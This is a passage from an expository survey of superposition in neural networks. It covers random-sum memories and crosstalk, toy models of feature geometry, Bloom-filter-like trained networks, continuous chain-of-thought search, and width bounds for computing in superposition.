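Subtracting the strongest items first suits very unequal weights. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-4B, whose feature weights fall off steeply, and then replaced the model's activation vectors with their reconstructions. This raised the prediction loss by 0.10 with an autoencoder that read all features at once, and by 0.04 with one that subtracted them in turn. But a better reconstruction does not show that the autoencoder has found the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested such autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with unequal weights and features that tend to occur together. The autoencoders that subtracted features in turn improved their reconstructions by exploiting the crosstalk, without learning the true features.

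Unequal weights can also be useful. Frady and colleagues analyse memories that shrink the old sum slightly before each addition, so that recent items stay readable in an endless stream. If the factor is 0.95, the squared weights never add up to more than 10.3, so the crosstalk never exceeds that from about ten items of weight 1. After 20 further additions, an item still has a weight of 0.36, which is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the crosstalk.

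### Background noise

Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every entry of the sum adds σ² to the variance of each score, because item vectors have length 1. The total variance for an absent item is k/d + σ², so the noise has the same effect as storing dσ² extra items. In 1,000 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 is equivalent to ten extra items. With 20 items stored, it raises the expected number of false positives from 2 to about 19. The noise in each entry is about three times as large as any one item's contribution, but most of it cancels in the dot product.

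The effect of noise also depends on when it enters. Frady and colleagues consider noise whose variance in each entry equals that of an item vector. If it enters once, at readout, it acts like one extra item. If it enters with every addition, it doubles the crosstalk variance and so halves the number of items the memory can hold at the same accuracy.

Deliberate interference can cause errors with far less strength than random noise. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* proves that the test at threshold ½ tolerates any disturbance shorter than ½ − kμ, where μ is the codebook's incoherence. Random noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 3.2 in 1,000 dimensions, but its effect is only that of storing ten extra items. An attacker can raise an absent item's average score to the threshold by adding half of that item's vector, a disturbance of length ½.

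### Rescaling the sum

Some systems rescale every sum to a fixed length. Many language models do this to their activation vectors with an operation called RMSNorm. Vompa points out that rescaling multiplies signal and crosstalk by the same factor, so their ratio does not change and an adjusted threshold gives the same answers as before.

A fixed threshold does not work for sets of different sizes if each sum is rescaled to length 1. The sum of k random item vectors has a length of about √k, so a stored item scores about 1/√k after rescaling. That is 0.5 for four items and 0.22 for 20, so a threshold of ½ would reject almost every member of the larger set. The equivalent threshold is 1/(2√k), or 0.11 for 20 items.

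After rescaling, crosstalk for absent items has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, however many items the sum contains. A fixed threshold of 0.11 in 1,000 dimensions therefore keeps the false-positive rate near 2 in 10,000 as the set grows, but it misses more of the stored items. With 80 items, it misses about half.

Rescaling also makes a strong item cause mainly misses instead of false positives. Without rescaling, adding one item of weight 10 to a set of 20 ordinary items produces about 740 false positives. After rescaling, the strong item takes up most of the fixed length and lowers the average score of the ordinary items to 0.09. With the threshold still at 0.11, the test makes about 2 false positives but misses roughly three quarters of the ordinary items.

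## The superposition hypothesis compared with random storage

For each input, a layer of a neural network produces an activation vector with d entries, one per neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, this vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

activation vector ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here wⱼ is the direction of feature j, and fⱼ is the feature's value on that input, which is 0 when the feature is absent. The superposition hypothesis adds that m is larger than d, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and that the network can tolerate the overlap because few features are active at once. If both hypotheses hold, an activation vector is a sum vector with unequal weights.

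### Where the hypotheses came from

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out both hypotheses in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the ideas are older. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns for words from the text around them. They found that starting with the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Arora and colleagues that is closer to superposition. Under a simplified model of text, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each occurs.

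Both hypotheses are now standard assumptions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relied on them to search a commercial language model for millions of features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the core hypotheses of its field.

Neither hypothesis defines a feature. If "cat" and "car" are features, one could also describe the same activation vectors using "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", although these seem less natural. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular. A random-sum memory doesn't have this problem, because its designer chooses the items.

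Garg and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis often combines two claims. The first is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the second is that a dot product can recover each feature's value from that vector. Recovering the values this way takes many more dimensions if it must work for every combination of active features.

### Overlap and recoverability

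Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. Such neurons are common, but they do not prove superposition.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron then responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature now affects both neurons, so the neurons look polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so there is no crosstalk, and rotating back recovers the original values exactly.

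The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which neurons respond to mixtures of quantities because of the computation they perform. A network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so its neurons respond to sums and differences of x and y, although there are only two quantities to represent. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that have enough neurons for every feature but still end up with several features on one neuron because of random starting weights and the training penalty.

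Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions instead of the neurons. A group of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Overlap: each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the group.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder recovers every feature in the group with R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

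R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. It is 1 for perfect recovery, 0 for a decoder that always outputs the feature's average value, and negative for a worse decoder. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Three directions in a plane always overlap, but they count as superposition only if a decoder can recover the features.

The second condition concerns average error over the inputs that actually occur, so it is weaker than a guarantee for every input. The definition also does not require more features than dimensions, since two overlapping features in a large space could meet it. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension, which can exceed 1 only if directions overlap.

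### How the two schemes correspond

| Random-sum memory | Layer of a neural network |
|---|---|
| Possible item | Feature |
| Item vector | Feature direction |
| Codebook | All feature directions |
| Stored set | Features active on the current input |
| Sum vector | Activation vector |
| Dot-product test | Weights of a neuron in the next layer |
| Threshold | Bias and activation function |
| Crosstalk | Interference |

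One neuron in the next layer can carry out the dot-product test with threshold ½. If its weights match a feature's direction and its bias is −½, its output after ReLU is positive exactly when the feature passes the test.

The main difference from random storage is that training fits the directions to the data instead of drawing them by coin toss. Training can arrange features so that they rarely interfere, which lowers the error rate on ordinary inputs, but the formulas for random codebooks then no longer apply.

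Feature values can also be graded. Text can be slightly or strongly sarcastic, and a later layer's computation may depend on the degree. A threshold that removes crosstalk also removes some of this information. Suppose a bias of −0.3 suppresses crosstalk of up to 0.3, and the neuron's weights are scaled up so that a feature with value 1 still produces an output of 1. A value of 0.5 then produces 0.35, and a value of 0.2 produces 0.

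In a random-sum memory, all item vectors have length 1 and all mistakes count equally. Features in a neural network, however, differ in how often they occur and how much they help the network's predictions, so training can give a common, useful feature its own direction, make less valuable features share directions, and leave some out.

A network can produce a useful output without a complete list of its active features. A sum can be accurate enough for testing single items even when a full list read from it is mostly wrong, so a capacity estimate that requires a correct list could be far below what a layer can usefully represent. But false positives matter if they affect many neurons in the next layer. A decoder may also recover a feature that the network never uses.

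### What small trained networks learned

Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 whether training produces superposition at all. Their toy networks differ from a random-sum memory mainly in that training chooses the codebook:

1. The input is a list of m feature values. Each is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The network multiplies each value by the feature's direction and adds the results, which gives a vector with d entries.
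3. To reconstruct a feature, it takes the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU.
4. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The network is a "tied" autoencoder, meaning it uses the same direction to store and read each feature. *The Persian Rug* (2024) studies a version with separate directions for storing and reading.

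With five features in two dimensions, the network represented more of them when they were rarer. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as a pentagon.

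A network without ReLU never used superposition. Its loss, in simplified form, has two parts. A feature with importance I and direction w adds I(1 − |w|²)², which is 0 when w has length 1. Every ordered pair of features (i, j) adds Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², the penalty for feature i interfering with feature j. Squaring makes positive and negative overlaps raise the loss equally, and representing more than d features never lowers the loss.

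With ReLU, if feature i is active alone with value 1, the loss it adds at feature j becomes Iⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)², where bⱼ is the bias. Negative overlaps add no loss if the bias is zero or negative, and a negative bias also removes the loss from small positive overlaps. This matters most when features are rare, because an active feature is then more likely to be the only one. If five features are each independently active 10% of the time, about 80% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

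The transitions were abrupt. In a network with two features and one dimension, a small change in rarity or importance could switch the best solution from dropping a feature to storing both in opposite directions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the experiments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also found a solution that the original study had missed, in which two common and important features share the same direction and the network confuses them.

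With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of rarity, because the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. As the features became rarer, they formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a shape with eight corners). These shapes often occupied orthogonal subspaces, so each feature interfered only with others in the same shape. In a random codebook, by contrast, every item overlaps slightly with almost every other.

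Unequal features distorted the shapes. When one feature in a pentagon became rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together became orthogonal if there was room.

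These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but only in very small networks with artificial data. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to their model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, later proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of similar networks whose activation functions are powers. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

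### How features share the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + … + (wᵢ · wₘ)²].

The denominator includes the feature's dot product with itself, so for directions of length 1 the capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. A feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a triangle, each feature has two overlaps of −½, so its capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In a pentagon, each feature has capacity ⅖.

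The capacities add up to at most d. To prove this, let G be the m × m matrix of dot products between feature directions, and let P be the matrix that projects orthogonally onto the column space of G. Since PG = G, each diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the dot product of column i of P with column i of G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Gᵢᵢ² is at most the product of the two columns' squared lengths. Column i of P has squared length Pᵢᵢ, and the squared length of column i of G is the denominator of Cᵢ, so Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of P add up to the rank of G, which is at most d.

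By the same measure, each of 10,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions has a capacity of about 1/(1 + 10) = 0.091, for a total of about 909 out of a possible 1,000. Random directions therefore waste little capacity when there are many more features than dimensions. With only 2,000 vectors, the total is about 667, so arranging them carefully can increase it more.

Scherlis and colleagues also calculate how a network should divide its capacity among features when it must compute a weighted sum of their squares with too few neurons. In the best solution, giving a little extra capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. Features more important than these get a full dimension each, and the least important get none.

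In this network, sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability on 1% of inputs, and 0 otherwise, has a kurtosis of 100. With that kurtosis, features whose importance differs by a factor of up to about 50 can share dimensions. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the network gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest.

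Capacity describes only the geometry. It does not determine how accurately a decoder can recover a feature, as the simplest case of sharing shows.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the case of two features, each present independently with probability p. The network has one dimension and stores them with opposite signs, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. This is 1 if only feature 1 is present, −1 if only feature 2 is present, and 0 if neither or both are present.

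A ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are present, in which case it misses both. That happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder achieves

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 1%, R² is 0.99.

The best linear readout explains only half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. The covariance of f₁ with h equals the variance of f₁, and h has twice that variance, so their squared correlation is ½. For p = 1%, the best linear estimate of f₁ is h/2 + 0.01. This gives 0.51 instead of 1 when only feature 1 is present, and −0.49 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is present.

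The alternative is to store feature 1 alone and always report feature 2 as absent. This has a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for storing both features with opposite signs, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the decoder reports feature 2's average value instead of 0, sharing is better when p is below ⅓.

This example adds to the random-sum account by showing that the sign of the overlap matters. Incoherence depends only on the overlap's absolute value, so opposite directions get the worst possible value, 1, just as identical directions do. But no decoder can tell which feature is present if the two directions are identical, whereas a decoder for opposite directions fails only when both features occur together. Random signs in one dimension would make the two directions identical half the time.

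The same arrangement works in more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 features can form 1,000 opposite pairs, one per axis. A threshold of ½ never produces a false positive, and it misses active features only when both features in a pair are active. The table compares the expected number of errors for this arrangement and for 2,000 random directions, when the active features are chosen at random and each has value 1.

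| Active features | Opposite pairs | Random directions, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 37 |

With 20 active features, random directions do better than opposite pairs because the many small overlaps mostly cancel. With 50 or more, opposite pairs do much better. They would do even better if training paired features that rarely occur together. However, this arrangement can store only 2d features.

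Shi and colleagues derive a general version of the limit on linear readouts. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, it implies that a linear readout explains at most d/m of the variance on average. For m = 10,000 features in d = 1,000 dimensions, that is 10%.

A random-sum memory is an example of superposition that needs a nonlinear decoder. In the running example, with 20 of 10,000 items stored in 1,000 dimensions, the raw dot products predict which items are present with an R² of about −9, because the variance of the crosstalk is ten times that of an item's presence. Applying the best threshold, 0.62, leaves about 0.11 errors per set and raises R² to 0.99. A poor score for a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is missing from the activation vector.

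### Can activations be treated as a random-sum memory?

The main argument in favour is that the arithmetic is the same if the linear representation hypothesis holds. Crosstalk then adds up in an activation vector as it does in a sum vector, and a neuron in the next layer can apply the dot-product test. A network also doesn't need to find a special arrangement of directions, because random directions already achieve most of the available capacity when m is much larger than d.

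The random-sum account also explains a weakness of the toy networks, similar to the one that the attack on a known codebook exploits. Elhage and colleagues made deliberately chosen changes to the input, with a size of at most a tenth of the average input length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes.

However, learned directions are not random. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia word lists, the directions for the months formed a circle that reflected which months occur together. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though their directions overlapped. In a network with 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, the 522 most frequent words passed a linear test with a threshold of R² = 0.5, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. A single formula for random vectors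 can't predict such differences between words. It is still useful as a baseline, since crosstalk well above or below the random level shows that training has arranged the directions.

It is also easy to count too many items. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to state the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. Its vectors for the cities formed a map, although the training data contained no correlations between cities. The network had learned two graded features, the coordinates. Keeping only those two directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Counting each city as a separate item would give 1,000 features instead of two. The vectors are still weighted sums of features, but both features are always active, which violates the assumption that few are active at once.

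A network may store some information in a form other than a weighted sum. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives nonlinear representations and dense binary codes as possible examples, but predicts that linear features will explain most behaviour. Shi and colleagues reply that a claim about superposition requires only the features it covers to be linear, not every concept in the network. This answers the objection for those features, but anything else in the activation vector acts as background noise when a decoder reads them.

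The essay also questions the toy networks because their loss penalises even tiny positive crosstalk, which might have no effect in a real network. In that case, the regular shapes may be misleading, and many small overlaps would do little harm. This objection favours the random-sum account, in which a threshold removes small crosstalk.

The exponential growth in the number of features that a layer can represent also assumes that k stays fixed. If every feature is active on 0.2% of inputs, 10,000 features give an average of 20 active ones, and 20,000 give 40. Elhage and colleagues conclude that when features have a fixed frequency, their number can grow only in proportion to d. The limit is looser if the additional features are much rarer. Ten million features, each active on one input in a million, would add an average of only ten active ones. The number of features a layer can represent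 therefore depends largely on how quickly their frequency falls as more are added, which has to be measured in real networks.

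## Networks that use a stored set

A layer of a neural network computes new features from those in its activation vector, often with fewer neurons than new features. Crosstalk then affects the new features, and later layers can amplify it. The easiest cases to study are small trained networks in which the experimenter chooses the stored set.

### A trained network that resembles a Bloom filter

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary is usually larger than the dimension of the activation vector. This "softmax bottleneck" rules out some probability distributions. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, argue that a model can still give accurate probabilities to the few most likely tokens. Their method inverts a matrix that depends on the chosen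 tokens, which a trained network is unlikely to do. Gibson (2026) therefore trained a small network to see what it would do instead:

1. Draw k tokens at random from a vocabulary much larger than the activation vector, with a random positive weight for each.
2. Multiply each token's vector by its weight and add the results. This sum is the input.
3. Pass the sum through one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and add the layer's output to the sum.
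4. Compute a score for every token from the result, and convert the scores into probabilities.
5. Train the network to give each of the k tokens a probability of 1/k and all other tokens 0.

The network therefore has to recover the set and discard the weights. After training, the weights from tokens to hidden neurons fell into two clusters, so each token in effect had a binary codeword, the group of neurons for which its weight was large and positive. The codewords looked random. The weights from the hidden neurons back to each token's score were negative for exactly the neurons in that token's codeword.

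Gibson's hand-built version shows how such weights can work. Each token gets a few random positions, and its vector has a 1 there and a 0 elsewhere. In the weighted sum, a position holds 0 if no stored token uses it, and at least the smallest weight otherwise. Let c be a number no larger than the smallest weight. One neuron per position then replaces the entry x with

x − ReLU(x − c),

which is 0 for unused positions and c for used ones. This is a Bloom filter multiplied by c. A token's score is proportional to the number of its positions in use, so all stored tokens tie for the highest score. The trained network did something similar. Entries that belonged to stored codewords varied widely before the hidden layer and fell within a narrow range after it.

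The errors also resembled those of a Bloom filter. For most random sets, the network split nearly all the probability almost equally among the right tokens. It did clearly worse on a small, separate cluster of sets. In the cases Gibson examined, the codewords of the stored tokens together covered the whole codeword of an absent token, which then received about the same probability as the stored ones. An absent token with one uncovered neuron received only a small share. The network could also handle sets of more than k tokens, although training had never included such sets.

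This method makes errors rare instead of making every error small. With 20 of 10,000 tokens stored, a Bloom filter of about 575 positions has a 1% chance of any false positive, and 96 more positions reduce the chance to 0.1%. With raw dot products, reducing the squared error tenfold takes ten times as many dimensions. But a threshold on the dot products also makes errors exponentially rare, so the advantage comes more from the nonlinear step than from the binary code.

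Gibson could not explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal. The large weights varied in size, and an estimate of the scores from these weights predicted worse performance than the network achieved. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found similar puzzles on a different task. One was that a trained network outperformed the hand-built versions. Gibson also stresses that there is no evidence that large language models use this mechanism to produce their probabilities.

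Some attention heads, the components of a language model that compare the current token with earlier ones, test for membership in a set. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, identifies heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models that respond to whether a token has appeared earlier in the text. In the smallest GPT-2, one head's false-positive rate rises with the number of distinct tokens the way a Bloom filter's would. Two others have rates of 0–4% even with 180 distinct tokens. A Bloom filter with 64 bits, one for each dimension of the head, could not achieve such low rates with that many tokens. However, a head can compare the current token with each earlier token separately, so a low error rate does not show that it has compressed the set into 64 numbers.

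### Several search paths in one vector

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token at each step. This vector could represent several possible steps at once.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this idea on directed graphs, networks of points joined by one-way links. The model receives a list of links, a starting point and two candidate destinations, and has to decide which destination can be reached from the starting point. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can do this in D continuous steps, where D is the graph's diameter. The best known method for fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps takes on the order of n² steps for n points.

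In this construction, the continuous thought is the sum of the vectors of the points reached so far. Each step tests whether the starting point of each link is in the set by taking the dot product of its vector with the sum, then adds the endpoint vectors of the links that pass. For example, suppose links run from A to B, from A to C and from C to E. The sum first contains A, then A, B and C, and then all four points. A written chain of thought has to choose between B and C, and it reaches a dead end if it chooses B.

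The proof assumes that the token vectors are exactly orthogonal, so they need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and there is no crosstalk between them. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of superposition mathematically distinct from the superposition of features. With near-orthogonal vectors, a false positive could add an unreachable point to the sum, and later steps would follow the links from that point too.

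Zhu and colleagues also trained such networks, and a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts outperformed a 12-layer one that wrote out its steps. The training data contained only the best path, but the continuous thoughts still represented several alternatives. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer transformer. A measure of how strongly the network follows local links stays bounded during training, which keeps the network from putting too much weight on one path.

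Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found much less superposition in models that had first learned to predict ordinary text. They first tested Soft Thinking, which replaces each chosen token with a mixture, a weighted average of token vectors, and needs no extra training. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, replacing the mixture with its most likely token barely changed the internal activations (average cosine similarity 0.996). They conclude that the model collapses the mixture within its first few layers. However, there was usually little superposition to collapse, because the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, the same as a choice among about 1.2 equally likely tokens.

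Their second test used models trained for continuous thought on questions about graphs. The table shows accuracy before and after removing the continuous thoughts.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained on text | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained on text | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
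| 4 layers, trained from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models did not need their continuous thoughts. In GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first step, so the model had learned to copy the answer forward as a shortcut.

The models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. But their accuracy without them was 13.8%, far below guessing between two candidate answers, so removing the thoughts probably disrupts the network in other ways too. The thoughts represented both the correct next point and other possible next points, which is better evidence for superposition and suggests that parallel search can emerge from training. These experiments do not test whether it works when the vectors have to overlap, because the models had 768 dimensions and a vocabulary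 of only 40 tokens, so every token could have had its own orthogonal direction.

### Computing new features from overlapping ones

The simplest use of a stored set is to classify it by a weighted vote of its items. *Sketching and Neural Networks* (2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer can do this from a compressed input whose dimension is of order k·log(m/δ), where δ is the share of inputs the network may get wrong. However, if the network decodes each item with its own ReLU neuron, the hidden layer is as wide as the uncompressed input.

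Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of an image model that detects a car by computing "wheels at the bottom" AND "windows at the top". A set of m such features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs:

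1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that after ReLU it is positive only if at least two of its features are present.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, of which three are present, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to every feature with probability 5%. Any two features share about 25 neurons. If both features are present, the average output of those neurons is about 1.05. If only one is present, it is about 0.10, because some of the shared neurons also connect to another present feature. If neither is present, it is below 0.01. With a threshold of ½, all 499,500 ANDs, about 50 times the number of neurons, are correct for about 99% of random sets of three.

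Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger, uniform guarantee. For a fixed k, on the order of log⁸(m)/ε² neurons are enough to read every AND to within ε for every set of at most k features. This bound shows how the number of neurons grows but is a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ of a million is about 25 billion, or one neuron for every 20 ANDs, even before dividing by ε².

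That bound assumes each input feature has its own axis. If the inputs are also in superposition, their crosstalk enters the computation, and the sufficient width rises to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. So even if a probe can read an AND from a trained model's activations, training may not have created it, and later layers may not use it.

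### Why computing takes more width than storing

For fixed k and accuracy, the width needed to store features grows only with the logarithm of their number. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing a specified list of features takes a much larger width. Their proof counts how many different tasks the network's weights have to distinguish.

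For example, a network might receive the sum of the vectors for two of m items and have to replace each item with its partner under a fixed relabelling of all m. The input and output vectors for the items are fixed in advance, since otherwise the designer could build the relabelling into the output vectors. Each of the m! possible relabellings needs a different network, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is of order m log m. A network of width d and fixed depth has of order d² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, d must be at least of order √(m log m).

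The table applies this count to a single d × d matrix of 8-bit weights. For comparison, it gives the dimension that Vompa's bound requires to store two items with a 1% failure probability.

| Items | Enough to store two items | Needed to relabel them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 306 | 1,520 |
| 100 million | 380 | 17,700 |

Increasing the number of items a hundredfold barely changes the dimension needed for storage, but it increases the width needed for relabelling about twelvefold. Relabelling requires a table of instructions, while storage does not, because the codebook is random and the reader of the memory already has it.

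Adler and Shavit apply the count to relabellings and to chosen lists of ANDs, with two features present at a time. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of a specified set of test inputs. They also construct networks that nearly meet the bound, with width of order √m′·log m′ for m′ output features.

This is consistent with the much smaller width for all pairwise ANDs. That layer computes the same outputs for every task, and the readout weights, which the bound on neurons doesn't count, determine which AND is used. In Adler and Shavit's setting, the network has to select the right ANDs and output them in a code that the next layer can use. The following table compares the results, ignoring constant factors.

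| Task | Width | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | log m is enough | Fixed k and accuracy |
| All ANDs of m separate inputs | log⁸(m)/ε² is enough | Fixed k, every set, chosen readout |
| All ANDs of m overlapping inputs | √m/ε², times log factors, is enough | The same, with a designed codebook |
| A chosen list of m′ ANDs | √m′·log m′ is enough | At most two features present, exact output |
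| The same list | √(m′ log m′) is necessary | Fixed depth and precision |

### How crosstalk builds up over layers

A network that computes in several steps also has to keep errors from growing. A layer might read every item's score from the sum vector, multiply each score by a new random vector for that item, and add the results. If the scores were exact, this would copy the set into a new codebook. But crosstalk gives absent items small nonzero scores, so the layer writes all m items into the new sum, most with small weights.

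Let V be the variance of the error in each score. Next time, each score keeps its old error and gains new crosstalk from the k stored items and the m small errors:

new V ≈ V + (k + mV)/d = V(1 + m/d) + k/d.

With 20 of 10,000 items stored in 1,000 dimensions, each layer multiplies the variance of the error by about 11. The standard deviation grows from 0.14 to 0.49 after one layer, 1.6 after two and 5.4 after three. A stored item's average score stays at 1, so the growing error soon makes the set unreadable. More than d item vectors can't all be linearly independent in d dimensions, so no matrix can map each of them exactly to an unrelated new vector.

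A nonlinearity between reading and writing stops this growth. For example, the function

2·ReLU(s − ¼) − 2·ReLU(s − ¾)

turns every score s below ¼ into 0 and every score above ¾ into 1. Any crosstalk smaller than ¼ then disappears completely.

If every layer restores exact zeros and ones, crosstalk doesn't accumulate across layers, and only the probabilities of failure add up. Ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1% have a total failure probability of at most 1%. With new random vectors in every layer, meeting this stricter limit per layer raises Vompa's bound for the example from 2,320 dimensions to only about 2,690. However, the function above takes two neurons per item, or 20,000 in total, so the network no longer uses fewer neurons than features.

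Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with correction layers that share their neurons. They sketch a proof that such a network can imitate a Boolean circuit (a sequence of simple logical operations) with n values at each step. If at most k of these values are 1 at any step, a width of about n^(2/3)·k² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network needs twice the circuit's depth and fails on a negligible share of inputs. Even ignoring the logarithmic factors, this saves neurons only if k is smaller than n^(1/6), which is 10 when n is a million.

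Correction also depends on how clearly the features are stored. Hänni and colleagues give an example in which a threshold can read each of two features, but no single layer can make their AND readable by a threshold. Adler and Shavit keep errors from accumulating by recovering the exact values and re-encoding them at every stage.

If language models compute in superposition, they should suppress small disturbances in random directions more strongly than disturbances along feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated early activation vectors towards candidate feature directions, such as the average difference in activations between matched sentences about men and women, and measured how far they had to rotate them before a late layer's activations changed substantially.

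The test compares pure directions with mixtures of two. The model of the response uses an exponent p to describe how the effects of two directions combine. If only the overall size of the disturbance matters, p is 2, and an equal mixture has the same effect as a pure direction. If p is above 2, mixtures have less effect. The measured exponent was about 2.3 for directions from matched sentences, between 2 and about 2.3 for directions from sparse autoencoders, and about 2 for random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations.

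These results fit the prediction, but the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, a mixture needs a disturbance only about 5% larger than a pure direction does. The true features of these models are also unknown. The experiment shows that the network responds differently to some meaningful directions than to other directions, but it does not identify a correction layer or show that the network computes more features than it has neurons.

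### Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues tested computation in superposition on a small network. The network has 50 hidden ReLU neurons and has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Without superposition, it could handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution would give, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

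Bhagat and colleagues disputed this in a paper from the same year. The original network embeds its inputs as random near-orthogonal vectors in 1,000 dimensions and has a residual connection, which passes the embedded input directly to the output. Reading the output with the same vectors adds crosstalk. Bhagat and colleagues show that the network is therefore equivalent to a simpler one with the target

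ReLU(x) + Mx,

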